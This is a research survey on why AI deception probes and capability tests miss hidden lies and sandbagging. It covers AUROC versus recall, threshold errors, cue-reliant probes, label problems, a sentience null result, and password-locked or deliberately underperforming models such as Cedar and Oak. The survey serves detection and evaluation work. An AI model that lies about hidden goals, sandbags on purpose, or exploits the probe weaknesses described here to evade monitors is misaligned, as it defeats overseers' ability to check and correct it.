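The acceptable rate of false negatives depends on the claim being made. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a lie detector with moderate sensitivity can still help as one auditing tool among several. Claiming with 95% probability that a model has no hidden goal requires much higher sensitivity. If the model was equally likely to have a hidden goal or not before the test, and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a null result supports that claim only if the detector catches about 95% of cases.

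### How a high score can hide misses

A probe that monitors every reply of a widely used model has to keep false alarms rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 replies a day, ten of them deceptive. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, people would have to review about 1,000 honest replies to find at most ten deceptive ones. Evaluators therefore set a low false-alarm rate and then measure recall, the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags at that rate.

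AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag half of the honest replies. The table gives the recall of a probe whose scores for honest and deceptive replies are normally distributed with equal variance.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks a deceptive reply above an honest one 19 times out of 20, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it misses half of the deceptive replies.

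Actual recall can be lower than the bell curves suggest. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When users of the free version asked about this goal, a probe separated the model's denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe's recall was 2%, no better than flagging replies at random, whereas the bell curves would have given 14%.

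### Deception probes and later benchmarks

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe (*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, 2025). They gave a language model the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They then tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading.

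Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their deception probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is an average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the calibration replies. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from whole replies instead, the same probe's detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. If a reply were equally likely to be deceptive or honest before testing, a null result would then leave a 21% probability of deception instead of 4%.

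Later benchmarks were harder for this kind of probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Gemma-2-9B with ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies and reported an average AUROC of 0.689. On a dataset where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually rated an honest reply as more deceptive than a deceptive one.

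When they trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained something that separated honest from deceptive replies, and the general probe missed it because of its training. (Some of these near-perfect probes may have relied on cues peculiar to one dataset, so their scores don't show how clearly the model encodes deception itself.)

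The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. They chose them using the test data, which exaggerates the gain, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that targeted probes often beat the general one when the kind of deception is known in advance.

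An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which kind of behavior to look for could run several targeted probes. But with five probes, each one's false-alarm rate has to be about 0.2% to keep the total at 1%. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 and normally distributed scores, this stricter limit lowers recall from 83% to 66%.

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, compared with 0.91 when researchers prompted the original models to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which means it flagged lies only four percentage points more often than honest replies.

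Cooney and colleagues also trained a probe on answers to the question "did you lie?", and it did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A separate language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only lies for which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

### More varied training data

Training probes on more varied examples may reduce false negatives. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that deception probes for the Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC on styles outside that data was about 0.98.

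Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations of 28 types, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They also built probes that read six layers and many tokens at once. To test the probes, they gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

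The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the strongest probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. Each detector's threshold was set on the test data, so recall in practice may be lower. Scores were still rising when all the training data had been used, which suggests that many earlier probes were trained on too little data. Reading more layers and tokens helped most on the model Kimi K3, where the AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a set of single-layer linear probes.

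The improvement on hidden goals is harder to attribute to the probes. On eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the best-performing type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Measuring how strongly the model favored "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well, at 0.913. Researchers should run this easy baseline before crediting a probe with detecting a lie that the model's output would have revealed.

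Adding training data doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect kinds of lies missing from that data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) checks for this by training probes on lies that the model was told to tell and testing them on three other kinds.

### Cues that stand in for deception

A probe can score well on a benchmark by relying on text that gives the deception away, such as an instruction to lie. It will then miss a model that lies without such text. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval found in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* that removing this kind of evidence lowered the AUROC of probes by 10 to 30 points. A benchmark that leaves the evidence in will therefore understate how many lies a probe would miss when there is no such evidence.

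von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for subtler cues. They tested eight published probes on cases where a cue that usually accompanies truth accompanied falsehood instead. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer came in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience to instructions would rate the false answer as honest. Other tests made the false answer more probable than the true one, or had the model play a character who believed it. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests.

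They then trained a linear probe on simple facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. This is good evidence that separating truth from obedience in the training data helps. But they designed this probe after finding the weaknesses of the other probes, so it still needs testing on cues they did not anticipate.

The strictest way to exclude textual cues is to use identical text. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe separated their activations with an AUROC of 0.995. The two models were trained separately, so their activations could differ for reasons other than lying. However, the probes also separated true from false denials within single models, with AUROCs of at least 0.90 in five of the eight models.

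### When nobody is sure which replies are lies

Measuring a deception detector's miss rate requires cases in which the model is known to be deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such cases, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends.

The researchers give three reasons why a model that says something false may not be lying. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may be following a reflex, without aiming to mislead anyone. A model may also treat a prompt as fiction. In one benchmark, where the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and its "mask of professional calm". A prompt can also change what the model believes.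 When the researchers told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to abandon the claim, so it may not have been lying.

If some of the "lies" in a benchmark are honest replies, the measured recall is

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × false-alarm rate,

where e is the share of wrong labels among the lies. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check one widely used dataset, and it disputed 34% of the lie labels. If all of those replies were honest, a probe that caught 90% of real lies with 1% false alarms would appear to catch only 60%. Mistakes among the honest replies can do more damage. If 2% of them are really lies, a threshold that flags only 1% of the supposedly honest replies can't flag more than half of those lies, however good the probe is.

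Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. This avoids having to establish intent, but still requires knowing what the model believes. Another method labels responses using the model's written reasoning. These labels are clear when the model states its plan to deceive, but the method labels every unstated deception as honest.

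Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief and tested whether it affected other tasks. For example, a model that secretly believed the user was a woman should use feminine endings when translating the user's sentence into French. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of such cases. But researchers can confirm a belief only if some method reveals it, so these tests leave out the lies that are hardest to detect and may overstate recall.

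A miss can be difficult to interpret. One of these models gave wrong answers to maths questions in English and denied doing so, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe separated these denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example the model didn't believe it had the goal of giving wrong answers, so its denial wasn't a lie. This explanation is plausible, but the example may also have made an existing belief easier for the probe to detect. Researchers can't measure a miss rate if they can reclassify each miss as an honest reply afterwards, so they should decide what counts as belief before running the probe.

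Reliable labels are also hard to get for probes of test awareness. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in a deception benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The model can therefore recognise such tests when asked, but it may not have been thinking about tests while answering them, so its guesses can't serve as labels for a probe. Noël also found that these probes depend heavily on prompt wording, which is another reason to distrust a single null result.

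### A null result about sentience

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used truth probes to test whether models that deny being sentient believe what they say. They asked models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters about 50 general questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.12 when the questions were about itself and 0.97 when they were about humans.

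The probes were trained on yes-or-no questions with known answers. Part of the training data included instructions for the model to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by predicting the model's next word. The best probe, a logistic regression, gave "yes" an average probability of 0.98 on questions about human sentience and 0.07 on questions about the model's own sentience, which was consistent with the model's denials.

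In the study's positive control, Qwen3-32B denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and cybercrime, although it almost certainly does. The logistic regression probe indicated that the true answer was "yes", but two other kinds of probe did not. These two disagreed with the model on negated questions about its sentience, which could have meant that its denials were dishonest, but Kaiser and Enderby reasonably discount this because both probes were unreliable elsewhere.

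The control is weaker than it looks, because Kaiser and Enderby assumed that the model had the knowledge asked about in every training question on drugs, weapons and violent crime. The probe could therefore have learned to answer "yes" to any question about dangerous knowledge, without detecting what the model believes. Adding questions about dangerous knowledge that the model lacks would test this. The null result doesn't depend entirely on these training questions, because probes trained on general facts gave almost the same average (0.06) for Qwen3-32B's own sentience.

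Kaiser and Enderby don't state the smallest hidden belief they could have detected. The logistic regression mostly gives scores near 0 or 1, so an average of 0.07 over 51 questions corresponds to "yes" on three or four of them. If the questions were independent, the average score would probably lie below 0.14. If the model held a belief across most of the questions and encoded it like ordinary facts, the average should have been much higher. The study could have missed a belief that appears on only a few questions, or one that the model encodes differently from facts about cities and firearms.

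The title is therefore more accurate than the paper's opening claim that the models "do not lie" about their sentience. A stronger control would be a model trained to believe it is sentient but deny it. Even then, the result would concern what models believe about themselves, and those beliefs could be wrong.

### Finding abilities that a test has missed

A model can fail a test because the prompt was poor, the tools were missing or the model held back. If it fails all of 100 independent attempts, its success rate with that prompt and those tools is probably below 3%, but it might succeed often with a different prompt or different tools. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full ability.

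In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) created a way to measure how often elicitation fails. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password reveals the model's true ability, so researchers can check whether another method recovers it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it.

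In a contest run by Taylor and colleagues, one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose (sandbagged), and another team tried to identify those two. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. One sandbagging model, Cedar, improved less with different prompts than some honest models did, so its failure under many prompts was weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

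Deception probes gave high scores for Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, but the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. As a positive control, the team instructed the models to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose. They didn't rise for Oak, the other sandbagging model, so the team disregarded Oak's low scores instead of treating them as evidence of honesty.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, and Cedar's accuracy rose above the level it reached with the password. After the contest, the same method raised Oak's accuracy by about 35 percentage points on the one task where it had sandbagged. The password raised it by only 13 points, so fine-tuning had also improved the model beyond its original ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging gained about 10 points. Overestimating a dangerous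 ability is safer than underestimating it, but these extra gains make a rise in accuracy weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

Newer methods change activations instead. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) moved the component of the activations along one direction towards its value in honest runs. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance. Accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the component crossed a threshold close to the honest value. A researcher who made a smaller change would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the ability was absent. The relevant direction also differed between models that learned to sandbag through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a direction from one kind of model may fail on another. *Eliciting sandbagged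 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that removing the attention heads whose connections change most during sandbagging also recovers hidden ability.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained or told to. Evaluators also can't easily fine-tune a model on correct answers they don't know, such as the location of security holes that no person has found.

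### What to report with a null result

Developers publish safety test results in documents called system cards. When they report that a probe found no deception, the result is informative only if they also give the probe's recall on confirmed lies, its false-alarm rate at the same threshold and the kinds of lie tested. They should also give the number of independent cases, because a probe that catches all 20 lies in a test could still have a true recall of 86%. To rule out a recall below 95%, the probe would have to catch 59 out of 59 lies. Many transcripts from one model with one hidden goal don't count as many independent cases.

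The table lists methods that reduce misses, with the evidence for each and its main cost.

| Method | Kind of miss it reduces | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, with the threshold set on whole replies | Misses hidden by a high AUROC or a faulty threshold | Cooney and colleagues: recall corrected from 96% to 73.2% | Many honest examples that resemble real use |
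| Train on many kinds of lie and styles of text | Lies unlike the training examples | Hollinsworth and colleagues: still improving at about 153,000 examples; Kumar: AUROC of about 0.98 on new styles | Collecting and checking the data |
| Read several layers and tokens together | Signals that a single-layer probe reads poorly | Hollinsworth and colleagues: AUROC of 0.98 against 0.89 on Kimi K3, little gain on most other large models | More complex probes |
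| Match the probe to the kind of deception | Lies that a general probe ranks wrongly | Natarajan and colleagues: average AUROC of 0.797 against 0.689, chosen on the test data | Knowing the kind in advance, or more false alarms |
| Separate truth from obedience and other cues in the training data | Lies that carry a cue associated with honesty | von Klinski and colleagues: new probe passed three tests, each older probe failed at least one | Careful design, and unknown cues remain |
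| Test on models with confirmed hidden beliefs | Misses that faulty labels conceal | Cooney and colleagues: balanced accuracy of 0.52 instead of 0.85 | Training the models, and only beliefs that some method can reveal |
| Fine-tune on a correct demonstration | Hidden or poorly elicited ability | Taylor and colleagues: recovered the ability of both sandbagging models | Access to weights, a correct answer, and gains in honest models |
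| Move activations towards their values in honest runs | Hidden ability that prompts don't reveal | Le and colleagues: 94–101% of hidden performance in eleven models | Access to activations, honest runs for comparison, and a direction that suits the kind of sandbagging |
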